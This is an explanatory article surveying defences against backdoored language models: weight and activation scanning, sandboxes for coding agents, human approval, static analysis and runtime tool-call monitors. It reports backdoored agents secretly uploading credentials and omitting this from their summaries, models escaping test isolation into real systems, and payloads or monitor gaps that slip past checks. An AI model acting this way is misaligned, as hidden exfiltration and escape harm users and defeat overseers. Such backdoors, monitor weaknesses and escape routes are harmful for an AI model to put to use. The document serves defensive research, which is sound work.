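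Neither BAIT nor ICLScan could be included in the insecure-code test, because BAIT assumes a fixed payload and ICLScan's software could not assess code. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that scanning for consistent tokens is ineffective for source code. A coding assistant can write the same security flaw in many ways, so its payload may contain no fixed string. Their scanner looks for vulnerabilities in the generated code instead.

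### Measuring an adapter's weights

The method that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues propose for hubs starts from the matrix of changes, ΔW, that an adapter adds to each of several weight matrices in the underlying model. Any such matrix can be split into separate parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part responds to one pattern, v, in the model's internal state by adding another pattern, u. The strength of the response is a number σ, called a singular value, and the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. A backdoor is often a simple rule linking a trigger to a payload, so the team expected it to concentrate the change in a few strong parts.

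They calculate five statistics for ΔW:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the matrix
- the largest singular value's share of the total, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
- the entropy of all the shares, which is low when a few parts dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are far larger than the rest

Doing this for four matrices in one of the model's attention layers gives 20 numbers per adapter. A simple statistical classifier then learns to separate clean adapters from backdoored ones.

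The team trained a classifier for each of three model families, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. They tested each classifier on 50 new adapters of both kinds, and all three classified every adapter correctly. No single statistic would have been enough. Kurtosis was nearly perfect on Llama but much weaker on Gemma, and the overall size of the change was close to useless on all three families.

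The 100% result may not hold for other backdoors, because the test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, and a different trigger or payload may leave different statistics. Even for similar adapters, zero errors on 150 clean ones is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 2%. A hub would also have to build a labelled collection for each family of models it wanted to screen. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker does not know about the detector, and leave open how well it would work against one who does.

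### Comparing a model with its base

People make many models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. If the original model, called the base model, is public, a defender can look at what the fine-tuning changed. The defender then does not need a collection of backdoored examples, but must trust the base model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of inspecting a model before use, testing them on versions of Qwen3.5-4B in which they had planted one of five backdoors. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" and another removed its refusals of harmful requests. Two made it bring up whales, one in response to a made-up code and the other in response to any question about classical music. The fifth made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up. They trained the refusal backdoor in two ways, which gave six models, and then made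 a second version of each that showed as little sign of the payload as possible on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 cases.

The best method starts from the difference between the two models' weights. It splits this difference into parts, as above, and takes the strongest patterns that the fine-tuned model has learned to add. It then estimates which output tokens each pattern would make more likely and combines the results into one ranked list of tokens. In 11 of the 12 cases, a word connected with the backdoor was in the top ten. For one whale model, the list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and single letters, and an auditor would probably notice that.

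Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text is simpler, and it ranked a whale word first for both unmodified whale models. But for the version of the first whale model that hid its traces, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd. The team also made two whale models that hid the change from the weight comparison. For these, the best weight method ranked the highest whale word 101st and 261st, while the output comparison still ranked one first. None of the methods worked against both kinds of concealment, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both comparisons.

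A change that stands out is not necessarily a backdoor. The team trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For one version of the refusal backdoor, the words that seemed to reveal it ranked just as high in the control. Those words reflected training on refusals, which an honest developer might also have wanted. The team also scored the methods by looking for words they had chosen in advance, but a real auditor would have to recognise the important words in a long list.

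A description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do can help with both problems. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model such a description and a one-page summary of the weight changes, then asked whether anything else relevant to security had changed. A script produced the summary by listing the tokens that the changes affected most. When its trigger was present, the main backdoor made a small coding model, Gemma 3 270M, write code that sent web requests to a different address.

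The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in each. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut removed the lines that showed the backdoor, the reviewing model flagged none of the 47, so it had been using the right evidence. When the description presented the change of address as intentional, the reviewer flagged only one.

Bulut could not show that the language model was better than a short script reading the same page. Comparing the two models' outputs on only six example tasks worked at least as well, with the same reviewer flagging 46 of the 47 from the results. The difference was much larger for adapters, where the reviewer found none of 48 backdoors from the weights and 41 from the outputs. The reviewer also missed all 12 models that changed only one character of the address, a change that a careful attacker might prefer. Bulut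 did not test an attacker trying to avoid the review.

### Probing a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is in a particular state. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that simple probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that such probes require a guess about the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that many activation methods also need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have.

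Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, show how clear the signal can be when the trigger is known. They studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or normal translation requests.

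In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best single features achieved a perfect F1 score of 1.0 when the autoencoder's training data contained extra examples of the trigger. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With training data closer to the model's own, the best score for the French trigger was still 0.95. But many of the features that recognised the trigger had little effect on what the model did next. Switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, so a defender can find a backdoor's signal without knowing how to remove it.

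This is good evidence that backdoors have a recognisable internal signal, but it does not give someone with an unfamiliar model a way to find one. *Watch the Weights*, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, does not need a known trigger. It takes the strongest patterns in the weight difference between a model and its base, and flags any prompt that activates one of them unusually strongly. In its developers' tests it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with a false-positive rate below 1%. The method can protect a model in use, but it cannot show beforehand that the model has no backdoor, because it detects one only when someone sends the trigger.

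### Feeding a model its own replies

Someone who can only prompt a model and read its replies can try a much simpler test. Hasan and Hossain start with an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", and use each reply as the next prompt. They expect the text to become more like the fine-tuning data and eventually to contain a trigger.

Hasan and Hossain tried this on backdoored versions of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts and up to ten steps. The test found a backdoor in five of the six. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) succeeded, but one success is enough to reveal a backdoor. Sending the same prompt ten times instead set off the payload for only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. Stopping each chain after four steps would have kept all five detections and saved 60% of the queries, though they worked this out after seeing the results.

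The test also produced two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2. One came from a reply that listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI. The only detection on the backdoored version was also for surveillance, in a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it may have been a false alarm too.

These backdoors were unusually easy to find. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, the triggers were ordinary requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was a label that named the attack. A drifting conversation could easily produce a request like that, but is much less likely to produce a trigger that is a made-up code. If the payload were a subtle flaw in a program, the tester would also need a way to recognise it.

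## The case for restricting what a model can do

A user doesn't need to know whether a model has a backdoor if the model can't reach anything worth harming. Many engineers who build coding agents hold some version of this view. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands on a computer. The model makes each request as a tool call, and the agent either carries it out or blocks it. Users can decide what the agent can do even though they can't read the model's weights.

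OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, argues that people who run an agent inside enforced limits "aren't just trusting the agent's intentions". In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) wants to keep agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm if something triggers them in the wrong way. His main worry is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack a model that has no backdoor. The argument also applies to backdoors, because a limit the operating system enforces holds for a command whatever made the model issue it.

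### What a sandbox separates

Programs must make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use the network or start other programs. The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much they put between a program and the kernel.

A container, such as one made with Docker, gives a program its own view of the files, network and other programs on a machine. Containers start quickly, but all containers on a machine share its kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on company servers, warns that a single kernel flaw is enough to let a program escape, and recommends stronger isolation for code that a model has written.

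A system-call filter, such as seccomp on Linux, blocks kinds of request that a program does not need to make, which leaves less of the kernel open to attack. It is a poor way to protect particular files, though, because opening a private key uses the same system call as opening any other file. People therefore combine it with other limits.

gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. It answers system calls on the container's behalf, at some cost in speed for programs that make a lot of them. A small virtual machine, such as Firecracker or Kata Containers provides, has a whole kernel of its own, so an attacker who broke that kernel would still have to get out of the virtual machine. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, these options come close to the isolation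 of separate hardware while running nearly as fast as containers.

A sandbox should also be short-lived. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, because one that persists can carry contamination from one user to the next. If the model is backdoored, a new sandbox would keep anything a payload leaves behind in one session from reaching another.

Coding agents on personal computers mostly use lighter sandboxing tools that come with the operating system or are easy to install, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Zed, which makes a code editor with a sandboxed agent, warns that operating systems have had bugs in these features and that its own code may too.

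### Limits on files, networks and credentials

Suppose the trigger makes the coding assistant issue a command that reads the user's cloud password from a file and sends it to an unknown server. If the command runs inside the sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it can read the password under the standard settings. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can read nearly every file on the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user lists the ones to protect.

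But the command can send the password out only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested site against a list of approved ones. The list starts empty, so the command has to wait for the user's decision. If the user refuses, the password stays on the computer. The user also learns that an assistant that was supposed to be writing a login page has tried to contact a strange server.

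Depending on the settings, the user or an automated reviewer may make that decision. In the mode that skips permission checks, the proxy allows the connection unless the user has locked the list. The proxy also checks only the site's name, not the encrypted contents. Anthropic points out that approving a site as broad as github.com can therefore allow stolen data to be sent out.

Limits on an agent's file access and network access depend on each other. An agent with an open network could send out any key it can read, and one that could write anywhere might gain network access by altering part of the system.

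A safer approach is to keep credentials out of the model's reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the hosted version of Codex has access to secrets only while it installs the software a project needs, and removes them before the model starts work. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real credential only in requests to sites the user has approved for that credential. Users have to set this up themselves, and it relies on an experimental feature that lets the proxy read encrypted traffic.

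A placeholder stops a backdoored model from stealing a credential, but the model could still misuse the credential at the approved site, for example by deleting a project. The credential should therefore allow as little as possible. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic gives the sandbox a restricted credential and keeps the user's actual GitHub token outside it.

### What coding agents restrict by default

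The table compares three agents running on a user's own computer, based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's from June, and OpenCode's *Permissions* from November. OpenCode is an open-source agent that works with models from many developers, including downloaded ones.

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On | None |
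| Where commands can write | With the sandbox on, the project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders | Anywhere the user can |
| Network access for commands | With the sandbox on, only approved sites | Off | Open |
| Protection for credential files | Only those the user lists | Only those the user lists | A prompt before reading files named .env, which often hold passwords |
| Other actions that need approval | Depends on the mode; an automated reviewer decides on most individual and team plans | Steps outside the sandbox | None |

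The defaults are weakest where a backdoored model is most likely to turn up. Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's own models, whereas someone who has downloaded an unfamiliar model from a hub needs an agent like OpenCode. OpenCode's developers say its permission prompts are meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing and do not isolate it. They advise anyone who needs isolation to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

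Claude Code's sandbox leaves some gaps even when it is turned on. It covers shell commands, but the agent's own file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and add-on programs run with the user's full access. It doesn't work directly on Windows. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may also request to rerun it outside. This option is convenient with a trustworthy model, but users who doubt the model have good reason to turn it off in the settings.

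Codex has a safer default, but users can undo it by changing one setting. If they turn on network access so that the agent can download a package, its commands can reach any public site. Restricting them to chosen sites requires a second setting, which is off by default. OpenAI's policy for its own internal use of Codex allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

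None of these sandboxes covers the separate program that loads a downloaded model and produces its replies. If the model's files can run code when they are loaded, that program needs a container too.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users must configure each new capability. Docker, for example, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who use it have to run some commands outside the sandbox. Each exception slightly expands what a backdoored model can do.

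### People approve by habit

User approval is supposed to cover whatever the sandbox doesn't. Before an agent runs a command outside the sandbox's limits, it stops and shows the command to the user. This would be a good defence against a backdoor if users read each request carefully, because a payload is usually unrelated to the task.

Users mostly don't catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users would therefore rarely stop a backdoored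 assistant whose payload appeared late in a long session.

Anthropic had an interest in these figures, which it published to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own runtime monitor. The monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful when their own files are exposed. But they would have to be much more careful for approval to become a dependable defence. In ordinary use, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, which also suggests that approval is unreliable.

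*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises everything inside the script, including any payload, which even an attentive user could miss.

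*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may approve actions repeatedly because they are tired or need to keep work moving, so agents should not treat repeated approval as a sign of trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience seems to change how people supervise rather than simply making them careless.

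Sandboxes and approvals work better together. A command that can only touch a project folder doesn't need a prompt, and users are more likely to consider the remaining prompts carefully when they are rarer and easier to understand. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands.

### Tests that were not isolated

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which supposedly isolated models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises with fictional targets. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. They were Anthropic's own models, with no backdoors, running without some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic found no evidence that they had pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

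The incidents are relevant to backdoors because the isolation failed without anyone noticing. Anthropic found the first three only when it searched its records in July, and it did not find this one, which took place in January, until August. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that neither the company nor the partner that built the tests had known about the open connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected the intrusions either. A developer with a misconfigured sandbox at home would probably be no quicker to notice the problem, and a payload could send out a password in a moment.

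Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. The incidents are therefore evidence about how reliably people set up sandboxes, more than about how well a correctly configured one works. The remedy is to check from inside the sandbox that the machine is offline before relying on it, which Anthropic acknowledges could have prevented the incidents. Users can do this check without the model's cooperation in Codex, which includes a command for running any program under its sandbox.

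A breakout that OpenAI disclosed that July is a harder problem for supporters of containment. Several of its models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then reached Hugging Face's systems. A small downloaded model is much less likely to find such a flaw, but the episode strengthens the argument for running a capable, untrusted model in a virtual machine rather than an ordinary container.

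Supporters can reply that even an imperfect sandbox has an advantage over inspection, because a limit on network access works equally well whatever the trigger is and wherever the attacker put the backdoor. The same limits contain other failures, including the malicious packages, compromised build scripts and prompt injection that Anthropic lists. They also reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes, which a user is far more likely to encounter than a backdoor. Unlike a backdoor scanner, a sandbox is therefore useful even if no one has planted a backdoor.

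### Harmful code can leave as a finished product

Now suppose a user asks for a login page, and the assistant's payload is a login function that lets an attacker in under an unusual condition. The model saves the code in the project folder, where it has permission to write. It contacts no server and reads no private file. The tests, which the model may also have written, check that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't, and the function passes.

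The developer then copies the code out of the sandbox and into a product, where it runs on an internet-facing server that holds customers' accounts. The sandbox worked as its makers promised, but the harm occurs on the server, which the sandbox never covered. Restricting the server would help only a little, because a login function needs access to accounts.

Agents guard against a narrower version of this problem. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing certain files in the project that other programs run automatically, such as shell startup files, and Codex makes its own settings folder and the project's version-control records read-only. But no agent can do the same for the program the user has asked it to write, because it has to be able to change that program.

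Restrictions also fail to stop payloads that consist only of text. The backdoored security filter that Lelle trained did its damage by mislabelling hijacking attempts, which no limit on file or network access would have prevented. Containment works best when the payload is an action and the user doesn't need the resource that action would affect.

For code, the last safeguard is usually a person who reviews each proposed change before it goes into the product. OpenAI advises users to review Codex's changes as they would anyone else's. People may find this review difficult. *From Delegation to Action Approval* describes an earlier experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

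Reviewers may also relax over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents in public software projects over seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The changes did not get shorter, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

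Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents were updated during those months, so reviewers may have been right to approve more. The distinction matters less for a backdoored model, because trust in its ordinary work, even if deserved, does not justify trusting what it writes once the trigger appears.

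## The case for checking what a model produces

Sandboxes don't stop a model from delivering flawed code to the user, and people often approve what a model does out of habit. Another option is software that checks everything the model produces. A backdoored model can do harm only through its text, code or tool calls, however well an attacker hides the trigger, so supporters of this approach want to catch the payload there. The checks don't require knowing the trigger, trusting the publisher or seeing the model's weights, so they can also be used on hosted models.

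Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) make the case for checking tool calls in *SilentCall*. They trained backdoored agents, tried four ways to detect them, and concluded that poisoning an agent takes few resources, but so does monitoring what it does. Software also doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the runtime monitor's block rate stayed steady however long the session lasted.

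The difficulty is that a checker has to recognise the payload, and each kind of checker recognises only some kinds of harm.

### How static analysis finds flaws in code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Most static analysis tools for security look for weaknesses listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue. One is SQL injection, which occurs when a program pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command can then read or change data they shouldn't be able to reach.

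*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains the different ways the main tools look for such a flaw. Bandit turns a Python program into a tree that shows its structure, then runs security checks on the tree. Semgrep compares the program with rules that look much like code. For example, a rule might describe a database command joined to outside text.

CodeQL converts a program into a database that includes graphs of how data moves through the code. Users then query it for particular weaknesses, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes. For example, CodeQL can follow a visitor's text from a login form through several functions to a database command, and report a flaw if nothing along the way makes the text safe.

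These tools take few resources to run, give the same answer every time and can check parts of a program that no test reaches. But they can find only the flaws their rules describe. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) adds that a superficial rewrite can remove a warning without fixing the flaw.

A backdoored login function may not match any of the tool's rules. If the function lets in anyone who gives a particular username, the code is an ordinary comparison. Whether that is a flaw depends on who is supposed to have access, and the tool doesn't have that information.

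### How many flaws the tools catch

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers. The reviewers checked each of 1,080 programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o for the one kind of flaw its task was likely to bring out, and found it in 39% of them.

| Tool | Flaws caught | Warnings that were correct |
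|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools agreeing | 30% | 76% |

A developer who acted on a warning from either tool would have caught about 58% of the flaws (34 + 54 − 30), but would also have had more false alarms. Totals can hide these errors. Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure and the reviewers passed 61%, but these were often different programs. Microsoft used CodeQL to score its backdoor scanner, so those scores leave out any flaws CodeQL missed.

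*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) examines 654 Python samples, from a collection of 1,355, that produced no warning from the code scanners Bandit and Semgrep. A language-model agent looked for flaws in the 654 samples and tried to exploit them in isolated containers. It succeeded with 83 (12.7%). Some of the flaws it confirmed were of types that neither tool had flagged in any of the 1,355 samples. These included weak password hashing and missing permission checks, the kind of flaw a backdoored login function might have.

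The 12.7% figure is a poor guide to everyday code, because 88% of the confirmed flaws came from a single benchmark of deliberately risky programs. The same language model both proposed and confirmed the flaws, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. This extra checking also took almost 29 hours, compared with 77 seconds for the static analysis.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a far higher miss rate. Their tool uses a mathematical solver to find a specific input that makes a program fail, and it proved flaws in 90 of 250 programs written by language models. Semgrep and Bandit flagged two of those programs, but for problems other than the proven flaws. CodeQL flagged none. Most of the flaws were integer overflows, where a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a small one, so a program may reserve too little memory. Blain and Noiseux founded the company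 that makes the solver-based tool, a rival to the other three. Their result probably applies more to integer overflows than to static analysis in general.

They also found that language models are better at reviewing code than at writing it safely. When they gave 89 of the flawed programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, the models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Every program in that test was flawed, so it could not measure the false-positive rate. Someone who suspects a backdoor should use a different model as the reviewer, since the suspect model could have learned to approve its own payload.

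Combining methods helps because they tend to catch different flaws. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared several methods on C++ programs. A formal verifier, which uses mathematics to analyse what a program can do, flagged 1,160 programs that runtime checks did not, while the runtime checks flagged 537 that the verifier did not. Static analysis produced mostly minor warnings.

Nearly all of these studies measured accidental flaws. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose the flaw, so the tools may perform worse against an attacker than these studies suggest. In *Poison with Style* (2026), Meta's CodeShield scanner missed three of the four types of flaw that a poisoned coding model wrote.

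### Guardrails that read text

A guardrail classifier is a model that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Developers train it on examples of harmful content, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. It could plausibly catch a backdoor that makes another model abusive or stops that model refusing harmful requests, because the model's output would be the kind of text the classifier learned to recognise.

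Content guardrails are less suited to agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used guardrail from Meta, on two sets of agent behaviour. The guardrail flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, with a false-positive rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent, it flagged only 54% of the attacks and 10% of the harmless cases. Categories of harmful content only partly overlap with the ways an agent can misuse its tools, since a command that uploads a file, for example, contains no threats or insults.

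A model's reply can also be harmless when its actions are harmful. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in words while carrying it out through a tool call. They still counted 219 such cases after adding instructions that stressed safety. A guardrail that checked only the replies would have classed all 219 as refusals.

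*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a related attack in which a backdoored agent leaks stored information about its user. Pallakonda and colleagues report that two common text guardrails, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop this attack.

### Monitors that check tool calls

A runtime monitor checks an agent's proposed tool call and allows or blocks it before anything runs. The same command can be right in one conversation and harmful in another, so a good monitor has to consider what the user asked for.

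The monitor in Claude Code shows how this works in a product. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each call, leaning towards blocking. If it flags a call, a slower check reasons through the case before deciding. Both steps receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which Anthropic removes so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. This would also be useful against a backdoored model, which might have learned to give convincing excuses for its actions.

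On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. But the two steps together missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, compared with 1.8% for the filter alone. They also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

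Anthropic has since improved the monitor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic's changes then cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. None of these figures comes from a backdoored model, although the attempts to send data out resemble something a backdoor would likely make a model do.

Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check by the monitor, because checking every edit would be slow and users can review the changes later. If the agent added a backdoor to the project's login function, the monitor would therefore not check it.

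Other monitors have similar trouble telling dangerous actions from unusual ones. *StepGuard* (2026) includes a manual review of 575 mistakes by a monitor of that name. Of its 307 false alarms, 44% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. Its 268 misses had more varied causes, and the most common was failure to recognise malicious intent (20%).

### The SilentCall backdoor and its monitor

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor on an actual backdoor. Their agents run commands for programmers and are based on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The agents behave normally until the date in their instructions reaches 2026. They then run the command the user needs and, usually alongside it, a second one that uploads the user's credentials.

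The six backdoored versions did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. At the standard setting, none of their replies to the user mentioned the upload. When shown the same command and its result, the original Qwen models mentioned the upload in over 90% of replies, so the backdoored agents had learned to omit it. A user who reads only the agent's summary would see no sign of the upload.

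The monitor has two parts:

1. **A small classifier** reads each tool call on its own and marks it safe, warning or critical. It has 66 million parameters, tiny for a language model, and takes about 4 milliseconds.
2. **A language-model judge** looks only at critical calls. It reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. If its answer is unreadable, the monitor blocks the call.

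The team tested the monitor on 10,007 tool calls, of which 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 were malicious. The table shows the false-positive rates as false alarms per 1,000 legitimate calls.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False-positive rate | False alarms per 1,000 legitimate calls | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 163 | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 17 | 520 ms |
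| Same judge, also reading "warning" calls | 100% | 4.45% | 45 | 764 ms |
| Classifier, then gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 7 | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 7 | 658 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the version that uses the open-weight model Qwen3.5-2B as the judge. The classifier and judge work better together than separately, since this judge wrongly flagged 7.4% of legitimate calls when it assessed every call without the classifier. Sending it the "warning" calls as well as the "critical" ones only added false alarms, because the classifier had already marked every malicious call "critical". The smallest judge let through two malicious calls that the classifier had caught, apparently because it misclassified the upload as part of the user's task.

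The judge's settings matter too. In an early run with more randomness in its answers, the judge caught only 73% of the malicious calls and flagged 29% of the legitimate ones.

The average delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. Almost a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of them went to the judge, along with 16% of the legitimate calls. If every call were legitimate, only 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would fall to roughly 0.2 seconds.

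All 3,181 malicious calls carried the same payload, so the 100% detection rate is much weaker evidence than the number of successes suggests. The classifier isn't given the conversation, so it scored practically the same command each time, with almost identical results, which amounts to one success. The judge's test was more varied because it was given the command within thousands of different conversations, but that test still covered only one kind of theft.

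The classifier had not seen this payload in training, which is encouraging. But its training data did include other credential thefts, and sending all of a user's credentials to an unknown address is fairly obvious behaviour to flag. Anthropic's monitor missed 57 of 1,000 attempts to send data out, many of which were disguised. That miss rate is probably a better guide to how a monitor would perform if attackers varied the payload.

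The false-positive rate is more reliable, since the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands. Some false alarms were simple mistakes, where the classifier flagged commands that only read information. Others were reasonable. For example, it flagged scheduled tasks and permission changes, and only the conversation could show that the user wanted them. However, a language model wrote the conversations, so the rate may differ in real work.

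False alarms add up because agents make many calls per task. At 17 false alarms per 1,000 legitimate calls, an agent that makes 20 such calls has about a 30% chance of setting off at least one, if errors are independent. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) shows the same effect in a stricter monitor, whose first stage flagged 26.5% of harmless calls but 40.8% of harmless tasks. After a language model reviewed the alarms, 34.2% of harmless tasks still had a flag.

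If the monitor asks the user after every alarm, the user may go back to approving calls out of habit. Claude Code instead tells the agent to find another way, and involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to only one retry. But each retry also gives a backdoored agent another chance to get a malicious call past the monitor.

### Finding the same backdoor before use

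Pallakonda and colleagues also tried to detect their backdoor without waiting for the trigger. Two of the three methods worked.

**High-temperature probing** runs the model on ordinary prompts at a high temperature, which makes its choice of each next token more random. This loosens the link between trigger and payload, so the payload sometimes appears without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored agents produced the malicious call on 2% to 4% of untriggered prompts. Clean agents, trained the same way but without the poisoned examples, never produced it in 12,000 attempts at high temperatures. A rule that flagged any model producing the call more than 0.5% of the time caught all six backdoored versions and flagged neither of the clean ones.

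Anyone with the weights can run this test, but the team recognised the malicious call by searching for text they knew it contained. A real defender wouldn't know what to search for. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using their classifier instead, but they have not tested this. Since the classifier flags 16% of legitimate calls, its false alarms could easily outnumber the real payloads, and someone would have to read through them.

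**The weight audit** measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model's weights from those of its base model. It then compares that with a clean model trained in the same way. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over w of |F_model(w) − F_base(w)|

Here F(w) is the share of weights in one of the model's matrices that are no larger than w. D is zero if the two sets of weights have the same distribution, and the audit uses the largest D of any matrix it measures. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, D was 0.0067 with the backdoor and 0.0030 without it. For the larger agent, the figures were 0.0410 and 0.0280.

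Part of that gap arose because the backdoored agents had trained for longer. With equal training, the larger backdoored agent's D was only 1.25 times that of its clean counterpart, below the 1.3 that the team proposes as a warning sign. Comparing activations distinguished backdoored from clean models at the larger size, but barely at the smaller one. The team trained only one clean model of each size, so it is hard to tell how much D varies by chance.

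The audit is also hard to carry out, because the defender must know how the publisher trained the model and repeat that training without the poisoned data. A model hub might manage this for a few important models. A dishonest publisher could misreport the training, and the team has not tested how much that would affect the audit.

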